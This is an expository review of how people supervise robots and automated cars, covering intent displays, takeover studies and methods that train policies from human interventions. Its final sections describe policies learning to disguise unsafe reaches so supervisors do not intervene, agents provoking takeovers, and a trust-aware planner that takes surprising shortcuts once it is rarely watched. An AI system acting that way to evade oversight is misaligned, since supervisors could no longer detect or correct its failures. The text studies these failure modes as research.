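The supervisor in McPherson and colleagues' experiment could tell that a vehicle had detected an obstacle only when the vehicle turned away from it, often at the last moment. With a screen that marked each detected obstacle, the supervisor would have known much earlier, and the vehicles could have kept to their short paths. Engineers have tried many such signals, from paths projected onto the road to spoken sentences. The best evidence about their effect on takeovers comes from cars.

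### Four kinds of announcement

A robot can announce its next action, its planned path, what it has detected or how uncertain it is. A person learns something different from each, as the kitchen example shows.

| Announcement | At the kitchen counter | Doubt it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | A voice says "picking up the cup" | Which object the arm is going for | Whether the arm has noticed the jar |
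| Planned path | A line of light runs across the counter to the cup | Which way the hand will go | Whether the elbow will clear the jar |
| Detected objects | A screen shows an outline around the jar | Whether the arm has noticed the jar | What the arm will do about it |
| Uncertainty | A lamp changes from green to red | Whether the arm is likely to fail | What might go wrong |

The choice matters because resolving one of a supervisor's doubts can leave another in place. In the earlier example, most of the 30% risk she estimated came from doubt about whether the arm would clip the jar, so she still had a 69% chance of taking over after learning the arm's goal. If that doubt was only about whether the arm had noticed the jar, an outline around the jar could lower her estimate of the risk to 5% and the chance of a takeover to about 7%.

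An explanation adds a reason to an announcement, such as "slowing down because someone is reaching across the counter". Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added spoken reasons to a car's requests for the driver to take over, and drivers came to understand the system's limits better. But explanations usually rest on the assumption that the machine perceives its surroundings correctly. For example, a robot arm that has failed to detect a jar can still give a sensible reason for a path that would hit it.

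### Silent failures

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it can't warn the driver. Researchers call this a silent failure.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to silent failures in a simulator. Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A head-up display, which overlays images on the driver's view of the road, showed one group colored boxes around the objects the car had detected. It showed another group a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran into it, or both.

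Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the dataset and missed the other 32. The type of display had no significant effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2), but with 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Darkness and hidden hazards clearly increased missed takeovers.

The displays did change the awareness and trust that drivers reported. Drivers who saw boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a questionnaire with ratings from 2.3 to 7. The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and the combined display raised it by 20.8, with ratings from 0 to 91.

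Wang, He and colleagues conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware, since more aware drivers caught more failures. There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, drivers rated their awareness after each takeover or crash, and someone who has just saved a pedestrian has good reason to rate hers highly. Second, the model's estimates give little support for showing the planned path. They show a gain of 0.33 through awareness and a loss of 0.34 by all other routes. The loss is too uncertain to count as a real effect, but the two figures roughly cancel out, so there is no sign of an overall benefit. For the boxes, the estimates show gains of 0.43 through awareness and 0.01 by all other routes.

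Other evidence is more favorable to displaying the planned path. In a motion simulator, 21 drivers had a display that constantly marked where the car would be one, two and three seconds later. Another 23 saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its lane. Nineteen of the 21 drivers with the constant markers avoided a collision, compared with 13 of the 23 with the arrow. They also took over the steering earlier, 3.1 seconds before impact instead of 2.0. Drivers with the constant markers could see them running toward the object, whereas the arrow group had to notice that an expected signal hadn't appeared.

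In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied a display that projects the car's planned path in front of the driver. *Walking the Line*, an abstract from a project led by Jung, describes a simulator experiment in which people monitored an automated car with or without its planned route on a head-up display. Wang, He and colleagues report that the projected path improved drivers' takeovers in silent failures.

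These results concern necessary takeovers. They suggest that a visible plan can help a supervisor catch a mistake. Legible motion has not yet been shown to do this.

### When the car is right

An experiment that includes only failures provides little evidence about precautionary takeovers. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, a driver who braked at the first hint of any hazard would have scored perfectly on all six events. The researchers classified takeovers at other times as errors but did not compare them between displays.

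Some evidence suggests that displaying a car's planned path reduces needless takeovers. In one experiment with a game steering wheel and a personal computer, showing the car's future position on the road made its plan easier to understand and reduced unnecessary interventions. In a later online experiment, 394 Australian drivers saw photographs of traffic with the car's intended path drawn on the road and said whether a human needed to intervene. They were right 87% of the time, and did better when the path was safe than when it led to a crash. Adding boxes around detected road users made no significant difference. But every photograph included a path, so the experiment can't show how many needless interventions the path prevented. Participants also had nearly five seconds on average to answer when the path led to a crash, and they didn't have to stop a moving car.

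Drivers interrupt a car that is behaving correctly much more often in some situations than in others. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), people rode in a car that an experimenter was secretly driving from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, the car went to a test track, where it braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Only 2 of 34 people intervened. They knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls, which may have made them more willing to leave the car alone. The paper cites much higher rates from simulator studies, between 15.7% and 25.5% when a car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and over half when a car was bringing itself to a safe stop.

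In that last case, the drivers knew they did not need to act and had taken a quiz to make sure they understood the car's messages. More than 70% of those with working controls still intervened in at least one of two maneuvers. On average, people stepped in after the messages appeared, mostly to overtake the obstacle on the left. Their main reasons were disagreement with the maneuver (67%) and lack of trust (13%). The interventions led to four crashes and five other dangerous situations.

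Clearer messages would probably not have stopped most of these drivers from taking over. They knew roughly what the car was doing and preferred to do something else, like the Porsche drivers who overrode the speed limit. An announcement may only make such drivers disagree with the car sooner.

Low takeover rates also make displays hard to test. If 6% of drivers interrupt a correct maneuver, as on the test track, and each driver experiences only one maneuver, an experiment would need about 750 drivers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that a display halves the takeover rate. Few simulator studies have even a tenth as many.

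### Showing uncertainty

Many studies of uncertainty displays use Level 3 cars, in which the driver may do something else until the car asks her to take over. In one experiment, Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed drivers a stylized heartbeat that quickened as fog thickened and the automation became less certain. Drivers divided their attention more appropriately and took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other task. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) point out that drivers might switch off such a display.

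Gerber and colleagues looked for a less intrusive design. In a simulator, 215 people watched entertaining videos on a head-up display while the car drove itself. One group saw only the video. A second group also saw bars beside the video that grew and changed from green through yellow to red as the car's uncertainty rose. A third had no bars, but when uncertainty was high, a message to check the environment replaced the picture while the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

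Interruptions made people alternate between the video and the road, and they alternated more when the bars had given them some warning. Without interruptions, people monitored the road less well with the bars than with the video alone. Perhaps they watched the bars instead of the road, or took a green bar as permission not to look. The researchers measured gaze and usability, so these results concern readiness to take over, not the decision to do so.

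An uncertainty display may help a supervisor even if it does not tell her what could go wrong. Suppose again that 30 of every 100 reaches would hit the jar. Without a display, the woman at the counter makes about 59 precautionary takeovers and misses 5 collisions. Now suppose a lamp is red for half of the reaches, 50% of which would hit the jar, and green for the other half, 10% of which would. If she adjusts her estimates to match these rates, she makes about 32 precautionary takeovers and misses 4 collisions.

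The lamp can do this only if the robot recognizes when it is likely to fail. An arm that hasn't detected a jar can't use its lamp to warn of a collision with it. Suppose all the collisions come from undetected jars, so the risk is 30% whatever the lamp's color, but she still trusts the lamp. She then makes about 41 precautionary takeovers and misses 13 collisions. A count of needless takeovers alone would show an improvement, although the lamp more than doubles the number of broken jars.

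### Trust is a poor substitute for takeovers

Many studies measure trust, but trust is not reliably linked to needless takeovers, so a display that raises trust may not reduce them. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiments, people did intervene less as their trust in the robot grew. However, McPherson and colleagues' learned safe sets reduced precautionary takeovers without significantly raising trust, and in the safe-stop study most drivers who intervened had reasons other than distrust.

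Higher trust can also be a bad sign. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, drivers rated their trust after every silent failure, when the car had just been about to hit something. Drivers who saw the planned path still trusted the car more than those without a display. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the displayed path was safe and 2.24 when it was not. A supervisor's trust needs to differ in this way, and an average over both kinds of photograph would hide the difference.

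Displays of a car's uncertainty have raised drivers' trust in one case and lowered it in another. Gerber and colleagues report that trust increased with a design by Beller and colleagues, in which smiley faces made hand gestures to convey uncertainty. Helldin and colleagues' display of seven bars lowered trust, but they argued that drivers' trust then matched the car's abilities better. Neither result shows whether drivers would take over less often when the car was driving well.

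Responses to takeover requests also don't show whether a driver would have stepped in without being asked. When a car asks for help, the driver no longer has to decide whether to take over, only how. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, found that visual displays did not make drivers react sooner to a request but did help them choose between braking and changing lanes.

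### Body motion, lights, text and speech

A robot can signal its next move to a supervisor in several ways. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* compared four of them on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot: body movements (leaning, crouching or raising its arm), flashing lights, a displayed phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", and the same phrase spoken aloud. Each of 210 people watched ten short online videos of Spot turning, starting to move, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crosswalk, and predicted what it would do next. In each situation, Spot followed the same basic path whichever signal it used.

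| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body motion | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

People who saw no signal did no better than chance at choosing among six answers. The test partly favors words, since someone who reads "TURNING LEFT" only has to pick "Turn Left" from a list. The videos also enlarged the robot's display, and the researchers had not optimized the body movements for legibility. The comparison therefore does not show how well text would work compared with a curved path planned for legibility, or with any movement when the supervisor is across a noisy room.

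Body motion made people more accurate but slightly less confident. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 when there was no signal. Text and speech raised confidence above 5.5. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals, even though accuracy ranged from 14% to 88%. Combining matching signals did not make people more accurate than a single explicit one.

In some videos, the signals conflicted. For example, the text indicated a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Confidence was lower than with matching signals, especially when body motion contradicted an explicit signal. But it was no lower than without any signal, and trust fell only slightly. The researchers had expected a larger effect.

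This is a mixed result for a supervisor. Small accidental contradictions, such as a lean that the robot needs for balance, may not alarm her much. But a contradiction can also be her best evidence of a fault. If the robot says "picking up the cup" while its hand moves toward the jar, she should be much less sure that it is working properly. Nobody in the study could stop the robot, so the study does not show whether people would have acted on the mismatch.

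### What announcements add and what they cost

A robot can announce what it will do before it moves. This is useful when the supervisor has only a second to act, because even the most legible path reveals nothing until the hand starts moving. An announcement can also convey facts that movement doesn't naturally express. For example, an arm could mark the jar as detected and still take the straight, efficient path to the cup.

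Some announcements are only as accurate as the robot's perception. If the robot misidentifies the jar as the cup, it will announce "cup", and the supervisor will learn of the mistake only by watching the hand. A planned path is easier to check because she can compare it with the objects on the counter. Detection boxes are harder to check when the robot misses an object, because she has to notice that a box is missing.

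Displays, signals and explanations all take attention. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, drivers shown both boxes and a planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those shown only boxes, which the researchers attribute to cluttered or excessive information. A display can also draw attention to things that need no response. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, highlighting objects in traffic with spheres caused unnecessary braking. Someone watching six robots on one screen would have to divide her attention among six sets of boxes, lines and lamps.

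How much a signal distracts the user depends partly on where it appears. A spoken "cup" lets the woman at the counter keep watching the arm, but an outline around the jar on a tablet makes her look away during the second when she might have to stop the arm. Projecting the outline onto the counter would let her see the jar, the hand and the signal together.

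## What a policy learns when takeovers are its training signal

A takeover that lasts only a few seconds can change how a robot behaves from then on if the robot learns from it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, and would have succeeded, when a woman at the counter grabs the arm. She pulls it back from a nearby jar and guides it to the cup by a wide detour. A training program can copy her actions, penalize what the arm did just before she grabbed it, or try to infer what she expected it to do. The robot learns different things from the same unnecessary takeover depending on which method is used.

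### Copying the correction

In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes the controls whenever she likes. The program adds her actions to the training examples and retrains the policy to act as she did in those situations. It doesn't use what the robot did before she stepped in, so a precautionary takeover does not mark the arm's reach as bad. The policy instead learns to back the arm away and go around from the point where she took over. If she steers well, the main drawback is a slower reach.

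Takeovers do more harm to training when the correction is a poor example. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard instead of learning to avoid the situation. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports a milder version in a driving simulator. The supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

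Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations and than the actions of a well-trained policy. The corrections often belonged to a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy that copies them strictly may mix the two. When four people supervised simulated robots, HG-DAgger made some progress but did less well than a method that treats corrections as hints about what to try.

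### Penalizing the moment of takeover

Luo and colleagues proposed RLIF, a method that learns from when people step in. They reason that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. The program gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0, so nobody has to write a formula for success at the task. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the highest total reward, and the policy learns to avoid takeovers.

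The penalty also affects earlier steps, because reinforcement learning values each action partly by what tends to follow it. With a discount of 1% per step, an action that always leads to a takeover ten steps later loses about 0.9 in value. A needless takeover can therefore lower the value of most steps in a good reach, and it carries the same penalty as a takeover that saved the jar.

Luo and colleagues assume that people step in more often after bad actions, so that good behavior is penalized less over many attempts. This assumption fails in the earlier kitchen example, where the woman cannot tell what the arm will do and takes over in 84 of every 100 reaches, whether they are good or bad. Because both kinds of reach are penalized at the same rate, the policy cannot learn from the penalties to choose the cup over the jar.

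Luo and colleagues compared informative and uninformative takeover timing in simulation. One kind of supervisor usually took over when its own action would have been better than the robot's by more than a set margin, while another took over at random. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, policies trained with the first kind scored 78 on average and those trained with the second scored 35, on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score. The gap was smaller in a hopping task, where the scores were 109 and 91.

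RLIF also did well when the supervisor could recognize good behavior but not produce it. When the supervisor's own hopping scored about 15, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger only 25. This supervisor judged the robot using a separate value estimate that was much better than its own skill would suggest. Making that estimate less accurate made the learned policies worse.

Luo and colleagues also prove that RLIF's worst-case shortfall is no larger than that of copying. The bound for copying depends on how well the supervisor acts, while RLIF's depends on the better of her actions and her judgment. But the proof assumes that the behavior she considers good would attract as few takeovers as possible. That assumption fails if she grabs the arm during good reaches because she can't read them.

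Results with real people are mixed. With a human operator stepping in, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts. But in Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests with four people, RLIF did not learn either of two simulated tasks in the time allowed. One possible reason is that people respond to stalled progress, as the same study found. If the last action before a takeover is no worse than usual, the penalty starts at the wrong action.

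### Modeling why the person stepped in

MILE can, in principle, allow for a mistaken supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for what a capable person would do. The other represents the supervisor's mental model, and they discard it after training.

Before training, the supervisor watches the robot make a few attempts, and the program fits the mental-model network to the same attempts. She then supervises, and the program records every step, including those where she did nothing. For each step, it uses the takeover formula to calculate how likely she was to step in. It needs no separate estimate of how good each action is, because an action that a capable person would choose about 2.7 times as often counts as one unit better. The program then adjusts the networks to reduce a combined error:

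J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

J₁ is large when the formula gives a low probability to what she did, whether she took over or left the robot alone. J₂ is large when the policy gives a low probability to her corrections. Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5, so the two errors count equally. Reducing J₁ changes both networks, while reducing J₂ changes only the policy.

When she leaves the arm alone, the program infers that she expected an action nearly as good as her own. When she takes over as a precaution, she may have correctly expected the arm to reach for the cup and disliked that, or she may have wrongly expected it to reach for the jar. Shifting the mental-model network toward the jar lets the program account for the takeover without making the good reach less likely.

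The record of a single takeover doesn't show which explanation is right. The mental-model network also starts out as an imitation of the robot's actual behavior, and Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate. Early in training, the program therefore favors the explanation that makes the good reach look bad. Recording what she expected the arm to do next would help distinguish the two explanations.

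MILE learned quickly on a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the copying methods did poorly. It also did well in simulation, but the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods.

### Many policies avoid takeovers

A supervisor who never takes over as a precaution can still give the robot too little information. Pronovost and colleagues explain why with a geometric argument about robots that learn only from an emergency stop.

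They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, called a polytope, usually in a very large number of dimensions. If d(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in situation s, and φ(s, a) is the probability that this makes the supervisor step in, the takeover rate is:

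I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

This sum is linear, so the takeover rate is like height above a table that the solid rests on. The solid may touch the table at a corner, along an edge, or across a whole face. The policies at the points of contact have the fewest takeovers, and Pronovost and colleagues call this set D_min.

If the woman stops the arm whenever it does anything other than the best action, only the best policy avoids takeovers. But if she stops it only when it is about to hit the jar, every policy that avoids the jar has a takeover rate of zero, whether the arm fetches the cup, waves about at the far end of the counter or never moves. A penalty for takeovers does not favor any of these policies over the others.

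Pronovost and colleagues define the informativeness of takeovers by the largest difference in task performance within this set:

Gap = sup Σ [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] r\*(s, a), over all d and d′ in D_min

Here r\* is the true reward for the task, which the robot does not know, and "sup" means the largest value the sum can reach or approach. A small gap means that takeovers are informative, since all the policies that minimize them do about equally well. If fetching the cup is worth 1 and staying still is worth 0, a supervisor who takes over only to protect the jar leaves a gap of 1. If she also takes over whenever the arm is idle or wandering, policies that idle or wander no longer minimize takeovers, and the gap shrinks.

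When the gap is at most ε, every policy in the set is within ε of the best policy in the set. This guarantee does not protect against a supervisor who stops good behavior. If she is so nervous that she grabs the arm whenever it moves, only staying still avoids takeovers. The gap is then zero and her takeovers count as perfectly informative, but the arm never fetches anything. The formula measures only how much the policies in the set differ, so designers also need to check that the set contains a good one.

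### The lunar lander

If several policies avoid takeovers equally well, the program needs some other way to choose. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no single rule for choosing is best for every task. Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, typically one trained on demonstrations, and tries to stay close to it. It maximizes the expected value of:

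Σ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

The first term penalizes takeovers. In the second, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities, π, have moved from the prior's, π₀. The factor γᵗ makes later steps count less. The weight ω is small, usually 0.001 in the lander tests, so avoiding takeovers takes priority, and closeness to the prior mostly decides between policies that avoid them equally well. Pronovost and colleagues show that, among policies that avoid takeovers, RLIF in effect selects the one with the most random behavior, a criterion unrelated to the task.

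In a test of RLIF and RIFT on a simulated lunar lander, a simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it was descending too fast near the ground. The RLIF policy learned to stay away from the ground, while the RIFT policy landed. Both avoided takeovers, so the takeover rate alone would not show which one had learned the task.

RIFT's performance is limited by the information it combines. When the supervisor's rule covered only the lander's horizontal behavior, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, which the rule did not discourage. The researchers also built a prior policy from takeover signals alone. It succeeded nearly half the time, but RIFT barely improved on it because the prior added no information beyond what was already in the takeovers.

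In another test, the supervisor also made precautionary takeovers, consistently stopping descents that were no faster than the expert policy's. RIFT responded by approaching the landing area more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Consistent needless takeovers can make a robot more cautious without preventing it from doing its job, as long as some way of doing the job remains acceptable. If the cup were within 10 cm of the jar and the woman stopped every reach that came that close, the arm would have no acceptable way to fetch the cup.

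### Late and mistaken takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues also made the simulated supervisor late or unreliable. It made false takeovers at random, when there had been no bad action, and missed takeovers on steps where it should have acted.

| Supervisor's errors | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Takeovers 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Takeovers 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
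| 80% chance of a false takeover in each attempt | 47% | 92% |
| 99% chance of a false takeover in each attempt | 59% | 61% |
| 80% chance of missing each bad step | 31% | 99% |

The RLIF results varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences in its column mean little, but long delays still clearly ruined its performance. RIFT held up until almost every attempt included a false takeover. Missed takeovers do less damage because they weaken the penalty without moving it to the wrong place. A false emergency stop also cuts the attempt short, so the policy gets less experience with the later part of the task.

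These results probably make precautionary takeovers look less harmful than they are. Random false takeovers add roughly the same penalty to every behavior, so they tend to average out. But when a supervisor can't tell what the arm is about to do, her errors depend on how it moves. She repeatedly interrupts good but ambiguous reaches and leaves obvious ones alone, and more data will only confirm the pattern. Pronovost and colleagues did not test their method with human supervisors.

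They also found that a policy can learn to avoid takeovers without any explicit penalty. If the program treats an emergency stop as the end of the task, the policy loses all the value it would have gained afterwards. In a lander test with the penalty set to zero, the policy learned to avoid stops from this loss alone, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to end the recording at the stop but still count the estimated value of continuing.

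### Agents that seek takeovers

A robot can also learn to provoke takeovers. Li and colleagues trained cars in a simulator with a person at a steering wheel, who could take over at any time. The training method, HACO, maximizes:

E[Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)]

Q estimates value, and the program learns it by rating the person's actions above the car's whenever she takes over. H rewards the car for varying its actions, and Q_int is the expected penalty for future takeovers. Training took about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 28% of the steps. The cars then reached their destination in 83% of test drives.

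When the researchers removed Q_int, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination. They attribute this to the car exploiting the person's help. Driving toward the edge forced her to take over, and the program rated her actions highly even though the car's own steering had made them necessary.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Li and colleagues ran this version once and tested the car without a supervisor. A car that had failed to learn to steer would also leave the road. A better test would compare how often the car headed for the edge with and without someone ready to take over.

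*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure with an extended version of the method. The car reached its destination in 85% of test drives with the full method and 2% without the takeover cost. Huang, Sheng and colleagues also ran this comparison only once, with a single driver. Their figures are surprisingly close to Li and colleagues', given that these were separate experiments with human drivers. Both papers report a success rate of exactly 39.7% in a related test where the person took over less often, so it is hard to tell how much independent support the later study adds.

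Better evidence for the mechanism comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus for steps during which a person is in control, to encourage it to explore where people have guided it. With a single estimate of value, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led the person to take over. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates. One adds the bonus for the current step only, and the other covers everything that follows and ignores the bonus. In tests with simulated supervisors, the full method worked about equally well when the bonus varied fiftyfold. Without the separation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

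Li and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they applied a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover. The car stayed at its starting point and completed no test drives. They attribute this to people reacting late. By the time the person takes over, the car may already be correcting itself, so the penalty falls on the correction. Staying still also avoids takeovers, as in the geometric argument, although HACO also learns from the person's own actions.

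Their solution was to make the cost depend on how much the two drivers disagreed:

Cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's)

An action here combines steering with acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the person does what the car was already doing, and 2 if she does the opposite. A precautionary takeover therefore has a cost of 0 if she drives as the car would have. The arm whose supervisor pulls it back from a good reach would still receive a high cost, because her action is nearly the opposite of its own.

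### Collecting takeovers while the robot is readable

Readable behavior could improve the training data by making takeovers depend more on what the robot is actually doing. In the kitchen example, suppose that 25 of the 100 reaches are heading for the jar, 5 are heading for the cup but will clip the jar on the way, and 70 are good. If the woman knows how common each kind is, then under the takeover formula RLIF would penalize about the following numbers of reaches.

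| What the motion reveals | Good reaches penalized, of 70 | Reaches for the jar penalized, of 25 | Clipping reaches penalized, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 21 | 4 |
| The goal | 6 | 25 | Fewer than 1 |
| How the reach will end | 2 | 25 | 5 |

When the robot's motion reveals nothing, 70% of the penalties fall on good reaches. When the motion reveals the goal, that share drops to about 20%, and the penalties strongly favor choosing the cup. But the policy still can't learn to keep the robot's elbow clear of the jar, because the woman can't tell a reach that will clip the jar from a good one and interrupts both at the same low rate.

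Earlier recognition could also bring the penalty closer to the decision that caused the problem. MILE would benefit because the supervisor's expectations would match what the robot is about to do, as the method already assumes. Copying would gain less because it never uses the robot's interrupted reach, though its examples would include fewer needless detours.

The Yale experiment cannot show whether legible motion produces a better policy, because its robot followed a script and did not learn from people's pushes. Its takeover counts are also too inconclusive to show whether legible motion would have produced cleaner training labels.

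A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one on takeovers collected during straight reaches and the other on takeovers collected during legible ones. Researchers would then compare how often each copy fetched the cup and how often it broke the jar when nobody could intervene. They would also have to check that what the policy learns from exaggerated curves carries over to the straight reaches the robot might use later.

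What the policy learns would also depend on whether it could alter the curves during training. If a planner adds the curves after the policy has chosen a goal, the penalty can change which object the arm reaches for but not how the reach looks. If the policy controls the whole movement, it can also reduce takeovers by changing what the woman believes about a reach without changing how the reach ends.

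## Whether robots learn to look safe

A takeover penalty falls by the same amount whether a policy makes failures rarer or only makes them harder for the supervisor to foresee.

### True beliefs and favorable beliefs

Dragan and colleagues' legibility score rewards a robot for motion that leads the supervisor to believe correctly what its goal is. A robot penalized for takeovers, however, benefits when the supervisor believes the reach will end well, whether or not that belief is true.

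When the arm is reaching for the cup, the true belief is also the favorable one, so the two measures agree. They conflict when the arm is reaching for the jar. The table combines the takeover chances from the kitchen calculation with the legibility scores worked out earlier for the two paths, now with the jar as the actual goal. The disguised arm, in the last row, follows the curved path for the cup and turns toward the jar at the last moment.

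| Motion of an arm heading for the jar | Chance of a takeover | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated curve toward the jar | Nearly 100% | 0.77 |
| Straight reach, still ambiguous when she decides | 84% | 0.63 |
| Curve that looks like a reach for the cup | 7% | 0.23 |

The takeover penalty favors the disguise, and the legibility score favors the open reach for the jar.

The penalty doesn't give the arm any reason to hit the jar. An arm that really goes for the cup, and shows it, also has a 7% chance of a takeover, so the penalty favors neither the genuine correction nor the disguise. Training will tend to find whichever is the smaller change. If the arm's camera confuses jars with cups, correcting the error may take many examples of both, while learning to approach the wrong object more calmly may take only a few. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the arm's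 movements vary during training and those the woman doesn't interrupt become more common.

Adding the legibility score to the reward would break the tie, because the genuine reach for the cup scores 0.77 and the disguised reach for the jar scores only 0.23. The program could work out the actual goal afterwards from where the hand ended up. However, a small bonus would not make an arm that still heads for the jar do so openly. Reaching openly raises the expected penalty by 0.93 and the legibility score by 0.54, so the score would need a weight of more than 1.7. RLIF, HACO and RIFT do not include a legibility term.

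### How long a disguise would work

A woman who keeps finding broken glass will stop trusting reaches that look safe. Suppose again that 25 of every 100 reaches head for the jar, 5 head for the cup but clip the jar, and 70 are good. If the arm shows its goal, she can tell which 75 reaches are for the cup. Five of those end in a collision, so she perceives a risk of about 7% in each and takes over in about 9% of them. The table compares this arm with one whose reaches all look like reaches for the cup.

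| Arm | Risk she perceives | Takeovers per 100 reaches | Broken jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 30% for every reach | 84 | 5 |
| Shows its goal | About 7% for the cup, nearly 100% for the jar | 32 | 5 |
| Disguised, before she notices | About 7% for every reach | 9 | 27 |
| Disguised, after she learns the true rate | 30% for every reach | 84 | 5 |

If takeovers are the only measure, the disguised arm does by far the best until she learns that 30% of its reaches fail. After that, the way its reaches look no longer reassures her, and the arm does no better than the ambiguous one.

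Training could still push the policy toward disguise even when she knows how often sound-looking reaches fail. Suppose the policy disguises 5 of its 25 reaches for the jar. Her estimate of the failure rate for sound-looking reaches rises to 12.5%, and the chance that she takes over during one rises to 23%. Total takeovers rise from 32 to 38 because she now interrupts 16 good reaches instead of 6. But a disguised reach for the jar draws a takeover only 23% of the time, while an open one nearly always does, so disguise is still the better choice for each of those reaches taken separately.

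Broken glass on the floor is hard to miss. A robot that only looked safe would go undetected for longer if its supervisors discovered the damage later, such as a hairline crack in the jar or a scratched part that fails inspection a week afterwards. It would also go undetected for longer if many supervisors each watched it for an hour and never shared what they saw.

### Trust-aware planning

A robot can also exploit its supervisor's favorable belief about it by planning, without learning from takeovers. The robot designed in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) does what its supervisor expects while her trust is low and takes efficient shortcuts once she rarely watches.

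The robot and its supervisor have different pictures of the task, so the robot's most efficient plan may surprise her. For each task, it can follow that plan or a less efficient but explicable one, which fits her expectations. The planner divides her trust into levels, and at each level she monitors the robot with some probability ω, which is lower when trust is higher. An explicable plan always raises her trust by one level, up to the maximum. A surprising plan raises it only if she isn't watching, which has probability 1 − ω, and later finds the job done. If she is watching, her trust stays the same or falls, and a stranger-looking plan is more likely to make it fall.

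The expected cost of a surprising plan is:

(1 − ω) × cost of the whole plan + ω × (cost until she stops it + penalty for not finishing)

The planner then minimizes the total cost over many tasks, giving less weight to later ones. With four levels of trust, it usually chose explicable plans at the two lower levels and the lowest-cost plans at the two higher ones. In a simulated Mars mission, a similar strategy had an expected cost of 179 starting from the lowest level of trust, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the astronaut expected.

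Zahedi and colleagues tested this with 79 people, nearly all of them students. Each supervised a simulated robot on a grid map for ten rounds, in tasks such as fetching coffee. Each round, they chose between watching the robot and labeling images for 100 extra points. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. Stopping a robot that was doing something wrong earned 50. The participants' maps differed from the robot's, and on three of the four maps the robot's optimal route looked impossible to them. After each round, they filled in a trust questionnaire, and their trust score determined the next task.

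| Robot's strategy | People assigned | Average trust in the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 0.74 |
| Random choice of plan | 20 | 0.55 |
| Always the cheapest plan | 17 | 0.39 |
| Always explicable | 18 | Not reported as a number |

Trust rose faster with the always explicable robot than with the trust-aware robot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.149). The average total cost, which includes the minutes people spent monitoring, was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the always explicable robot.

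Most of that gap comes from the fourth task, which people reached only at the highest level of trust. The explicable plan for that task had a cost of 500, and the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. The corresponding costs were 8 and 6 in the first task, 12 and 6 in the second, and 17 and 8 in the third. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 4,045 for the always explicable robot, which is more than ten rounds at these costs could produce, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong, though the direction of the difference is not in doubt.

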